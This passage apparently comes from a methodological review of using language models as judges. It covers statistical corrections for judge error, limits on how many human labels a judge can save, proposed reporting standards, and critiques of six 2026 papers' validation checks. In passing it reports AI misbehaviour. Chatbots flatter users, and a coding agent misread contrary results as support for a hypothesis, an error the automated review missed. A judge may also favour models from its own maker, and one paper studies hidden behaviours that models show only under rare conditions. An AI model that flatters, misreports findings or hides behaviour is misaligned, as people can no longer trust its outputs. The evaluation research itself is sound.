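The judge's raw score has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's errors. The misclassification correction removes the bias but gives a wider interval than the human labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate two error rates, one of them from just 52 outputs, and doesn't use the 74% pass rate from human labels on a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the misclassification correction.

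The last row uses a version of prediction-powered inference that gives less weight to a less informative judge. Chen and colleagues showed that, for pass-or-fail verdicts in large samples, this is equivalent to finding how often people pass the outputs that the judge passed and those that it failed, then applying those rates to all the outputs. People passed 140 of the 158 outputs that the judge passed (88.6%) and 8 of the 42 that it failed (19.0%). The judge passed 80% of all 10,000 outputs and failed 20%, so the estimate is 0.80 × 0.886 + 0.20 × 0.190, or 74.7%.

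Raw scores also distort comparisons between systems. With the error rates in this example, the judge overstates true pass rates below about 86% and understates those above it. If one system's true rate were 60% and another's 70%, the judge would report about 71% and 77%, a gap of about 6 points instead of 10, because it multiplies every difference in true rates by J.

### How many human labels a study needs

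Kim provides a formula for planning a study. In simplified form, it is:

1/n* = (1 − R²)/n + R²/N

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the number of outputs the judge scores, and R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores can predict. n* is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. In the example, R² is about 0.42, so the 200 labels and the judge together give the same precision as about 338 human labels alone.

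With a judge whose R² is 0.70, researchers can get the precision of 200 human labels from only 65 if the judge scores 2,000 outputs, or from 93 if it scores 400. They will always need at least 60, which is the 200 labels multiplied by (1 − R²), so running the judge on more outputs soon stops helping. With a weak judge, it hardly helps even at the start. If R² is 0.1 and researchers want the precision of 100 labels, doubling the judge's outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed only from about 95 to about 92.

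A researcher can also choose the interval first and calculate how many human labels it requires. To estimate the example's pass rate to within 3 points, people would have to label about 820 outputs without the judge and about 500 with it.

Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot study before they can use the formula. If the pilot overestimates R², they will collect too few labels and get a wider interval than planned.

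When R² differs between kinds of output, researchers can use fewer labels by sampling each kind at a different rate. Kim gives an example with 500 outputs of each of two kinds, where R² is 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The most efficient design uses 94 labels, 33 for the first kind and 61 for the second. A design with 150 for the first and 45 for the second uses more than twice as many for the same precision. The benefit over sampling both kinds at the same rate is modest, at most about 13% in Kim's comparisons.

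Some judges barely reduce the number of human labels needed. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings and found that even the best judge had an R² of 0.085 after calibration. By Kim's formula, such a judge could save at most 8.5% of the labels. Combining the scores with human ratings did not consistently improve precision, and the intervals were wider than with human ratings alone for every number of labels tested. Calibration removed nearly all of the judges' average bias, but replacing their scores with a constant did too, so an accurate corrected average does not show that the judge contributed anything.

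### The limit on label savings

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased correction can make human labels more than 1 / (1 − R²) times as efficient. When a judge evaluates a model at least as capable as itself, R² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels required.

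The result applies to binary scores, such as pass and fail, with labels on a uniform random sample. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The savings can be larger when judging is much easier or the evaluated model is weak.

Two judges with the same raw agreement can save very different amounts of annotation. In the example above, the judge agrees with people on 87% of outputs and the system passes only 74%, so the cap of two doesn't apply, but the judge's R² of 0.42 still limits the reduction in labels to a factor of about 1.7. The invented safety judge from the first worked example also agreed with people on 87% of answers (174 of 200), but people passed 90% of all 200, so the cap does apply. Its R² is below 0.01, and it would save less than 1% of the labels.

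Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MT-bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The best possible factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Using one judge's probabilities for each answer instead of its right-or-wrong verdicts raised the factor, but it remained below two for the strongest models.

The misclassification correction can require more human labels than using no judge. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity cannot beat human labels alone at any true pass rate unless both exceed about 0.85. At 0.90, it does so only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

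Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found much the same with newer models. Eight models judged each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the benchmark's answer key used in place of human labels. The misclassification correction reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a similar test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its scores would have taken four times as many labels as using no judge. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, which made labels 1.45 times as efficient.

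These figures are optimistic because they assume that researchers can choose the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers to label. In the 10,000-output example, that mix would be roughly 120 passes and 80 failures. With a failure rate of 26%, people would have to label about 300 outputs to find 80 failures. But the figures apply only to the misclassification correction. Tuned prediction-powered inference would do better on the same data, since at worst it gives the judge's scores almost no weight.

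### Unrepresentative samples

Labelling extra failures helps to test a judge on rare errors, but it invalidates the simple form of prediction-powered inference. Suppose the 200 labelled outputs in the example had been half passes and half failures, with the judge making errors at the same rates as before. The judge would pass about 65% of this sample and people would pass 50%, so the method would subtract almost 15 points and report a pass rate of about 65%.

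The misclassification correction would still give 75.7%, because it uses only the error rates. This is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer it despite its wider intervals. Researchers can sample unevenly and keep the narrower intervals if they record each output's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly. For example, they might label 100 outputs that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. Kim's method uses such weights, which are reliable because the researchers set the selection chances themselves.

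Neither correction works if the labelled failures differ from other failures in ways that affect the judge. If researchers collect mostly blatant failures, the judge will catch a larger share of them than usual, and its specificity will look too high. Lee and colleagues warn that length, style and type of prompt could all have this effect. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another correction based on error rates, which can also allow those rates to vary between kinds of output.

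### Error rates that differ between compared systems

If a judge made errors at the same rates on every system, researchers could measure those rates once and reuse them. This would save a lot of labelling, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that it can reverse a result. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

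| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Misclassification correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Misclassification correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

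In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the judge scored it well below Qwen, and correcting the scores with error rates shared by both models made the mistake much worse. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but it took twice as many labels and produced an interval too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which always needs labelled outputs from each system, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

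Researchers can compare J between systems before using the same error rates for them. In biology, this comparison would have revealed the problem. In maths, the difference in J was not statistically significant, but sharing the error rates still produced a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. A small difference in error rates matters more when the systems are close.

### Wrong human labels

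Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so they carry any human errors into the result. Suppose the annotators in the example pass every good output but also pass a tenth of the bad ones. If the corrected pass rate is 75%, the true rate would then be about 72%. Labelling more outputs in the same way would narrow the interval without removing this error.

A correction can make a good judge's score worse. OpenAI's factual-error grader for GPT-5, for example, tended to catch more real errors than the people checking it, so correcting its score to match their labels could have moved it further from the truth. On specialised questions, researchers therefore need experts to review at least some of the disagreements between the judge and the human labels before correcting scores with those labels.

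Lee and colleagues assume that the annotators never disagree or that researchers settle disagreements by a fixed rule. On a subjective criterion, a corrected pass rate therefore estimates only the rate these annotators would give under that rule, and other annotators or another rule could give a different figure.

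## Minimum standards proposed in 2025 and 2026

Correcting a judge's scores requires a sample of human labels, which many papers that use an automated judge never collect. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers proposed standards for papers that use one. Most of these groups want authors to compare the judge with human annotators, but they disagree about whether a public dataset is enough or people must label the study's own outputs. Few set a numerical threshold that the judge must meet.

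### Six questions or 45

Yang and colleagues wrote the shortest proposal, a checklist of six questions for language-generation papers, four about automatic metrics and two about judges. They recommend that authors test their judge on a public meta-evaluation if one covers the criterion, and otherwise have people label some of the outputs from their own paper for each criterion. For sensitive criteria, and for those on which the judge matches people poorly, authors should rely mainly on evidence from experts.

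The checklist doesn't define a poor match. If the weak correlations that Yang and colleagues found for fluency and coherence count as poor, authors would often need experts for these two common criteria even when a public dataset covers them.

Chehbouni and colleagues go into much more detail in *LLJ Cards*, which they released in September 2026. Authors fill in five cards with 45 questions:

| Card | Questions | What authors describe |
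|---|---|---|
| Context | 9 | The field, the task, the intended audience and the researchers' own background |
| Evaluation criteria | 9 | The concept, how they chose and validated the criteria, and what the criteria miss |
| Prototyping | 9 | The models and prompts they tried, hard test cases, and when they stopped tuning |
| Pipeline | 10 | The model version, access date, settings, prompt, cost and scoring method |
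| Evaluation | 8 | How they tested the judge, its limitations, and the harm that wrong results could do |

One proposed standard requires researchers to define what they want to measure before they choose a judge, so that the choice of judge doesn't determine what they measure. They must also consider whether the concept should be evaluated at all. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of researchers who apply human psychological tests to language models without first asking what the concepts mean for a model.

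Prototyping works like a pilot study. Researchers try out judges on a small set that mixes random cases with difficult ones and, if possible, disclose the results of this tuning. Readers can then see how many judges the researchers tried before choosing the published one.

Only four of the 45 questions are directly about whether or how the authors tested the judge, and none specifically requires human labels. An author could answer them with benchmark results or, if the judge's scores are used as training data, with the trained model's performance.

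### Languages, search engines and software

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. Four screening questions establish whether a paper uses a language model to evaluate or label text, or studies this practice. If any answer is "yes", 11 more questions apply. These cover whether authors state the languages in which they validated the judge, give confidence estimates for each language, and have people evaluate at least some outputs in each. They also cover whether authors describe the annotators' language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest.

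The checklist separates a model's skill as a judge from its general skill in a language. Citing work on a model's multilingual abilities, as Duwal and colleagues did for Nepali, would help show general skill but not skill as a judge.

The multilingual reviewers also recommend using a judge only when no existing metric is at least as good. They would keep a simple metric such as chrF alongside the judge where reference texts exist, because the metric can catch text written in the wrong variety of a language.

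In information retrieval, the study of search systems, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends using the same judge, prompt and settings for every system in a comparison. It warns against using a judge only to fill gaps in human relevance labels. If people labelled the documents that older systems found and a model labels the rest, a new system that finds different documents will be graded partly by a different standard. It also recommends using several judges and, "ideally", human validation on a representative sample. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of recurring mistakes in the field, treats continuous confirmation against human judgments as part of scientific rigour.

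Twenty-two researchers wrote the *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*. The eight guidelines distinguish what authors must do from what they should do, and specify which details belong in the paper itself. They call for authors to report model versions and prompts and to include an open model as a baseline. They list human validation as a "should" when no reference dataset or suitable metric exists.

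One of their examples shows why the choice of sample matters. Lubos and colleagues used Llama 2 to judge the quality of software requirements and found moderate agreement with experts on simple requirements but poor agreement on complex ones. A sample with only simple requirements would have overstated the judge's agreement with experts.

### Risk tiers in medicine

Li and colleagues based their framework, MedJUDGE, on the gaps they found in 49 healthcare studies. The requirements depend on how much harm a wrong verdict could do:

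| | Tier A: research and education | Tier B: indirect effect on care, with mandatory human checks | Tier C: may directly influence care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Relevant experts at one site | Board-certified specialists at several sites | Subspecialists at several institutions, with replication |
| Monitoring | Fix the judge's version and record dates | Recalibrate quarterly | Monitor continuously |
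| Error rate of the whole system | Below 30% | Below 10% | Below 5% |

A judge that compares chatbots on medical research questions would belong in Tier A, and one that checks medication alerts would belong in Tier C.

Li and colleagues suggest adding experts until each new one changes the agreement figure by less than 0.05, instead of setting a fixed number. This adapts the panel to the task, but agreement could settle at 0.2 or 0.8 and still satisfy the rule. They therefore also want authors to report how often the experts agree with each other before comparing them with the judge.

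### Tests that need no annotators

In every tier, a judge must first pass three bias tests. Its scores must vary by less than 5% when either the order of the answers or the scoring scale changes. On answers of controlled quality, the correlation between score and length must be below 0.2, so that length explains less than 4% of the variation in scores. None of the 49 studies tested the effect of changing the scoring scale, so none could show that its judge met even the Tier A requirements.

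Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, propose a datasheet that consists almost entirely of such tests. In a light sensor, dark current is the signal that remains when there is no light. For a judge, Usami and colleagues use the term for how often it picks a winner between two identical or empty answers. They also test pairs that differ in wording but meet the same requirements, showing each pair in both orders. The share of verdicts that wrongly name a winner is then:

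false preferences = stable + positional + ½ × one-sided

A judge has a stable preference if it picks the same answer in both orders, and a positional one if it picks whichever answer appears in a particular place. In a one-sided case, it picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, so only one of its two verdicts is wrong. If 100 pairs include 10 stable, 20 positional and 10 one-sided cases, 70 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, a rate of 35%. The breakdown shows whether the judge is responding to the wording or to the order.

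A judge that always declared a tie would have no dark current, so the datasheet also includes pairs in which one answer meets more requirements than the other. Usami and colleagues later used 102 pairs from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. Qwen2.5-32B judged every pair in both orders, with a neutral prompt and with a stricter one:

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Tie | Invalid |
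|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict | 120 | 16 | 67 | 1 |

The strict prompt cut wrong choices by more than half but also turned many correct ones into ties. With both prompts, the judge never picked a winner in the 102 pairs of identical answers, so the dark-current test alone would not have revealed the difference between the prompts.

These tests require few examples. If a judge declares a tie on each of 59 pairs of identical answers, researchers can be 95% confident that its rate of false preferences is below 5%. But the datasheet does not measure agreement with human raters, so a judge could pass every test and still rate safety or helpfulness differently from people.

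### Numerical limits

Chehbouni and colleagues set no minimum in *LLJ Cards*, because how good a judge needs to be depends on the task. They accept that even moderate agreement may be enough if it suits the intended use or matches the state of the art. Intended use is a sensible standard, but the state of the art is a weak one, because a judge that is bad at rating fluency would meet it if every other available judge were just as bad.

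Usami and colleagues set limits in their later tests. They require 95% confidence that a judge prefers one of two identical answers at most 5% of the time and chooses correctly at least 75% of the time. No more than 1% of its outputs may be invalid. One judge missed the 75% limit by half a percentage point, which they describe as a failure to certify it, not as evidence that it is useless.

The error limits in MedJUDGE are harder to defend. Li and colleagues derive the 30% limit from a benchmark in which they estimate that physicians disagreed about 27% of the time, then tighten it to 10% and 5% for riskier uses. But if two physicians disagree on 27% of the items, a judge can match at most one of them on each of those items, so it must differ from at least one physician on 13.5% or more of all items. A judge could meet the stricter limits on such a task only if the physicians first settled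 their disagreements.

There is also a problem with the calculation for systems that use several judges in sequence. If three judges each make an error on 15% of summaries, independently of each other, the share of summaries with at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 0.15)³ = 0.39

This exceeds the 30% limit. Li and colleagues write that correlated errors raise the total, but their formula gives about 0.19 for a correlation of 0.6, which is within the limit. Correlation lowers the total because when judges err on the same summaries, more of the other summaries are free of errors. Correlation does make majority votes less accurate. Three judges with 15% error rates would reach a wrong majority about 6% of the time if their errors were independent, compared with 11% at a correlation of 0.6.

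Li and colleagues say their thresholds need testing on real clinical tasks before anyone treats them as validated standards. For now, the thresholds are most useful for getting people to estimate a system's error rate at all.

### How the proposals compare

The table covers the five proposals with the most specific requirements for judges.

| | Yang and colleagues | LLJ Cards | Multilingual checklist | MedJUDGE | Usami and colleagues |
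|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample on the same task | Only if no public dataset covers the criterion | Not required | Some outputs in each language | Yes | No |
| Raters | Experts for sensitive or poorly matched criteria | Authors consider whether they need experts | Authors report language skills and expertise | Experts, added until agreement is stable | None |
| Human–human agreement | No | No | Authors consider possible disagreement | Yes, as a baseline | No |
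| Separate results | For each criterion | Non-aggregated results | For each language | By patient group and severity in Tiers B and C | For each type of false preference |
| Bias tests | No | General tests of reliability | No, but several judges | Order, scale and length | Order and identical answers |
| Judge version and prompt | No | Both | No | Version, access date and settings | Both count as part of the tested judge |
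| Revalidation after changes | No | A plan, if the evaluation continues over time | No | After every update | For each new configuration |
| Numerical floor | No | No | No | Provisional limits on bias and error | Limits on false preferences, correct choices and invalid outputs |

All five proposals recommend breaking results down instead of reporting a single figure. Four also recommend some evidence of how the judge compares with people or another reference, although Chehbouni and colleagues leave the choice of evidence to the author. The search and software engineering guidelines also support human validation and reporting the judge's version and prompt. Reporting agreement between human annotators has less support, even though readers need it to interpret the judge's agreement with people.

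None of the five standards specifies how many outputs people should label. They also don't require researchers to correct the judge's scores or formally test whether it can replace an annotator. An author could therefore meet most of these standards with 20 labelled outputs and a correlation too uncertain to be informative.

The advice on using several judges also varies. The multilingual reviewers and *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* recommend it, and Li and colleagues want judges from different model families for riskier uses. Yang and colleagues don't mention multiple judges in their checklist. Using several judges can show that a result depends on the choice of model, but agreement between them can't replace human labels.

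### Whether a public dataset is enough

Suppose researchers use a judge to score the coherence of hospital discharge summaries in English and Nepali. Under Yang and colleagues' checklist, they could run the judge on SummEval, which contains human ratings of coherence, and report how well its scores correlate with those ratings. They would not have to collect new ratings, even though SummEval's summaries are in English and cover news articles.

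The multilingual reviewers would accept existing reference labels for validating a judge only if the labels cover the study's languages, so a study of Nepali text would need labeled Nepali data. Li and colleagues require a check for each clinical task and rubric, so they would want medical experts to assess discharge summaries. *LLJ Cards* would let researchers list SummEval as their benchmark but would also require them to explain whether its definition of coherence suits medical documents.

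The evidence favours the stricter proposals. Agreement varied widely between the datasets in JUDGE-BENCH, and Usami and colleagues found large differences even within a single benchmark. On 485 tasks, one judge with a strict prompt agreed with the reference labels in 80% of its verdicts, enough to pass their overall test. On tasks that required precise instruction following, it agreed in only 58 of 154 verdicts (38%), so the overall result was a poor guide to how well it graded those tasks.

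Yang and colleagues' rule is still much better than citing someone else's agreement figure. It would be stronger if it required the dataset to resemble the study in more than its criterion. Researchers could also have people label 50 of the study's own outputs. Fifty is too few to measure agreement precisely, but it would probably reveal a collapse in agreement like the one in instruction following.

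### Conference and publisher rules

These standards have little force unless conferences and journals adopt them. Existing rules tend to focus on disclosure. According to the *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, the checklist at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, covers items such as the algorithm, the experimental setup and statistical reporting. The 2026 authorship policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computing research, requires authors to disclose AI used in the research itself. Such rules can lead authors to report a judge's name and settings, but authors can report both without comparing the judge's ratings with those of human annotators.

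In the review of over 2,000 papers described earlier, de Wynter concluded that conference checklists help reduce some of the faults the review identified but can't ensure rigour on their own. The review has no data on validation, so it only indirectly supports adding a checklist question about it.

The software engineering guidelines give reviewers specific advice and mark each item as a requirement or a recommendation. They only recommend human validation, so a reviewer who follows them can ask for it but can't treat its absence as a breach. Reviewers may also care more about other details than about human validation. Korn and colleagues surveyed 105 members of software engineering programme committees about reporting prompts. The items these reviewers considered essential correspond to the guidelines on model versions, prompts and limitations. Because the survey was about prompts, it doesn't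 show how they would rank human validation.

### Burden, box-ticking and validity

Small research groups could struggle to meet the more demanding proposals. A study of 37 languages, like the one by Sitaram and colleagues, would need qualified annotators for every language and 1,850 labelled outputs to have 50 in each. Many academic teams lack access to the multiple sites and certified specialists in Tier B. Navarro and colleagues take such limits into account in their guidelines for research on human–computer interaction. They weigh scientific concerns against authors' time, costs and page limits, and recommend a modest technical evaluation on representative inputs.

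But much of the work takes little effort. Authors already know their judge's version and prompt, and they can test for order effects without annotators. Chehbouni and colleagues limit the work by doing the most intensive testing on a small sample, and authors fill in the pipeline and evaluation cards only for the final judge. A group that can't afford ratings in 37 languages can still say which languages it checked and limit its claims to those.

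Authors may also treat a checklist as a formality. Sharing code or data, for example, does not ensure that others can reproduce the results. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and provided code or data, only five had packages complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the published results. A "yes" next to "Did you validate your judge?" could be just as uninformative. Reviewers could check the answer more easily if authors had to report the number of labelled outputs, the number of raters and the agreement for each criterion.

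A complete set of answers doesn't make a judge valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni et al.) found that research on judges mainly examines whether their scores correlate with human ratings and whether their explanations look plausible. Plausibility is weak evidence, because language models often sound convincing when they are wrong. Researchers pay much less attention to whether the scores measure the intended concept. An author could document every setting and report a high correlation for "helpfulness" when both the judge and the annotators were mostly rewarding politeness.

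*LLJ Cards* addresses this by having authors define and justify their criteria, but somebody still has to assess the justification. It is also unclear how much the proposals improve evaluations in practice. Usami and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown their tests reduce the harm from wrong verdicts. A conference could learn more by requiring human validation for one year's papers and having independent annotators re-rate a sample of outputs from before and after the change.

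## What papers of 2026 report when they do validate

Validating a judge can mean having three people label a thousand outputs or having fifty people compare ten pairs of reports. Six papers from 2026 show how much these checks differ. They aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common any practice is.

- *SciIntBench* tests whether models refuse to help with research misconduct.
- Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, test whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or posing as a replacement for human company.
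- *Beyond Third-Person Audits* tests whether chatbots give different advice to users with different names.
- Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, generate research ideas that are plausible but unlikely to occur to researchers in the field.
- Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train models to describe behaviours that they acquired in earlier training and show only under rare conditions.
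- Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, present Brain Researcher, a platform that guides AI agents through the analysis of brain scans. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who compared methods of correcting judges' scores.)

These are the main agreement figures from four of the papers:

| Study | Human labels | Judge and humans | Humans with each other |
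|---|---|---|---|
| *SciIntBench* | 997 responses, three annotators each | Kappa 0.857 and 0.868 (two judges) | Kappa 0.852 to 0.894 |
| Huang and colleagues, first check | 90 responses, two annotators each | Kappa 0.71 | Kappa 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | 180 responses, two annotators each | Kappa 0.65 | Kappa 0.73 |
| *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, technicality | 198 answers, three annotators each | Pearson correlation 0.569 | Pearson correlation 0.342 |
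| *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, helpfulness | Same | Pearson correlation 0.431 | Pearson correlation 0.148 |
| Artiles and colleagues | 10 pairs of reports, five experts each | Raw agreement 68% | Raw agreement 58% |

### Who the raters were

Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 paid participants online and required each to have a graduate degree, plus either verified expertise in computer science or a specialisation in AI. The three annotators in *SciIntBench* are anonymous and the paper doesn't describe their expertise, although recognising subtle misconduct takes some knowledge of research norms.

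Huang and colleagues used members of their own research group as annotators. They had also revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. Group members who share that reading will probably agree with the judge more than outsiders would. Even so, in the first check the judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86.

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, four of the five annotators were authors of the paper. Their technicality scores had an average correlation of 0.323 between two authors and 0.370 between an author and the outsider. The paper concludes that the authors' involvement did not inflate agreement. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison includes only one outsider. A bigger risk is that authors who expect a chatbot to favour high-status users will score its answers to match. The team reduced this risk by replacing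 users' names in the answers with a placeholder.

Kutsyk and Zieliński report a check against "six independent raters". That phrase could mean language models as well as people, so readers need a description of the raters before they treat the labels as human.

### What the raters could see

Raters should not know which system produced an output or what the judge decided. Artiles and colleagues hid which method produced each report and randomised the order within each pair. In *SciIntBench* and *EUDAIMONIA*, annotators assigned their own labels to the responses using the judge's criteria, probably without seeing its verdicts, though neither paper reports this.

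Seeing a judge's verdict can change people's minds, as it did for some annotators in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Reviewing and approving a verdict is also easier than labeling the output from scratch, so high agreement from such a check mostly shows that the judge made few obvious mistakes.

In one of Brain Researcher's benchmarks, three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the evidence cited for a claim existed and supported it. The share of claims they judged grounded rose from 4.6% without the platform to 22.0% with it.

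A majority vote among AI judges doesn't show that people would accept the same evidence. Most of the failures were matters of degree. Of 444 citations that failed with the platform, the judges classed 65% as real but off-topic and 28% as giving partial support. A more lenient judge might have passed many of these. A person who saw "partial support" next to a citation could agree with it, but might also have agreed with "supported". To validate such verdicts, people have to label the citations before they see the judges' verdicts.

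In the same paper, a coding agent counted statistically significant results as support for a hypothesis even when they pointed in the opposite direction. The platform's automated review missed this, and support looked nearly universal. A human reviewer found the mistake by inspecting the code and outputs, and would have been unlikely to notice it from the review's conclusions alone. After the correction, only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis.

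### How many items, and which ones

A check can look larger than it is when authors count ratings instead of outputs. Huang and colleagues report 180 comparisons between judge and annotators in their first check, but these cover only 90 responses. The 50 expert judgments in the study of research ideas cover only ten pairs of reports. Artiles and colleagues account for this by resampling whole pairs, which gives a 95% interval of 54% to 80% around the judge's 68%.

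A pooled figure can also hide the cases where a judge does badly. *SciIntBench* presents each research scenario in five ways. Four are requests for misconduct, from most overt to most covert, and one is a harmless request. Annotators labelled about 200 responses of each kind. These are the results for GPT-5.5, the main judge:

| Type of request | Agreement with human majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
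| Most overt | 87.5% | 0.616 |
| Overt | 93.0% | 0.858 |
| Covert | 77.7% | 0.545 |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 0.910 |
| Harmless | 99.0% | 0.870 |

The human annotators found the covert requests hardest too, and all three agreed on only 77.2% of those responses. This lower agreement is not visible in the pooled kappa of 0.857.

The pooled kappa also appears too high because of how responses were labeled. Raters chose between "compliance" and "refusal" for misconduct requests, and between "helpful compliance" and "false refusal" for harmless ones. The published agreement and kappa imply a chance agreement of about 36%, which suggests that the calculation treated these as four separate labels. But raters knew which requests were harmless, so they could not confuse one pair of labels with the other. On the misconduct requests alone, GPT-5.5 matched the majority on 707 of 797 responses (88.7%).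 Models refused about half of these requests, so chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.77. That is still good, and the figures for agreement between people are probably inflated in the same way.

Huang and colleagues ran a second check, with 20 responses for each of their nine rules, because the first had few examples for some rules. On flattery, the judge agreed with annotators 70% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time. Two alternative judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each agreed with annotators 65% of the time, so switching to either would not have helped. On invented personal details, the main judge's agreement was 97.5%. With only 20 responses per rule, a figure of 70% could be off by 15 to 20 points, but the gap on flattery is large enough to take seriously.

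In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, all 198 answers used to validate the judges came from GPT-4o mini, one of three chatbots in the study. The paper acknowledges that the judges' reliability on the other two is unknown. Agreement can change with the source of a text, as Kumar found with situation reports.

### Whether the baseline is fair

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, the judges have the advantage of a comparison with averaged human scores, but the published figures allow a fairer one. If every pair of annotators has the same correlation r, a further person's correlation with the average of three annotators would be:

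r × √(3 / (1 + 2r))

This gives 0.46 for technicality and 0.23 for helpfulness. The judges' 0.569 and 0.431 are still higher, so averaging explains only part of their lead. Selection may explain another part, because the team reported whichever model correlated best with the human annotations on each criterion. If they used the same 198 answers to choose the judges and to validate them, the published correlations are somewhat too high.

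The annotators also barely agreed on helpfulness. The correlation between individuals was 0.148, so only about a third of the variation in their average score reflects a shared view, and the rest is noise or personal taste.

Agreement was also low among the experts who compared research reports. Two experts chose the same report 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The judge agreed with the experts 68% of the time, but the interval for that figure includes 58%. The judge also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. Random guessing would match at least eight about 5% of the time.

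The judge's 68% agreement with individual experts is close to the highest score possible. The published numbers imply that even a judge that sided with the majority on all ten pairs would have agreed with individual experts at most 76% of the time. The results are consistent with the judge being about as good as an expert, but ten pairs are too few to support the stronger claim by Artiles and colleagues that it follows the consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

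*SciIntBench* compares its judges with the majority label, which also favours them, but it reports kappa for individual pairs too. Kappa ranged from 0.804 to 0.922 between one person and one judge, and from 0.852 to 0.894 between two people. These overlapping ranges support the claim that the judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, at least on average.

### Whether the check supports the main result

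*SciIntBench*'s main result is that models fail to refuse 71.7% of the most covert requests, and its validation supports this figure well. GPT-5.5's judgments differed from the human majority on only 7 of 200 such responses, so the failure rate it found on that sample can't be off by more than 3.5 points.

The validation gives less support to the middle of the ranking. The judge, GPT-5.5, found that models refused 55.5% of overt requests and 45.4% of covert ones, but it disagreed with human annotators on 7% of overt responses and 22% of covert ones. If enough of these errors lowered the covert rate or raised the overt one, the ten-point gap could disappear. Reporting the refusal rates from the human labels, which the paper already had, could have settled this.

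For *EUDAIMONIA*, the evidence supports the ranking of the models better than their scores. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.6, and Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rescore the same responses. The rankings were almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96 between any two judges, and Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate under all three. But Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.5% of checks according to Claude Opus 4.6 and in 41.2% according to GPT-5.4.

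The main judge agreed with people more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is a reason to prefer its figure. But Anthropic makes both that judge and Claude Opus 5.5. The judge was more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards every model, and the gap was 5.6 points larger for Anthropic's models than for the others. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how the judges treat any model with a low violation rate, which accounts for all but about four points for the Claude Opus models. The human labels could help show which judge is right, but the published comparison doesn't break them down by company or show whether the judge finds too many violations or too few.

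*Beyond Third-Person Audits* relies mostly on measures that need no judge, such as sentence structure and counts of hedging words. Its main judge-based finding is that GPT-4o mini gave more helpful career advice to users with high-status names, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide such a difference, but errors that vary with the user's status could create one.

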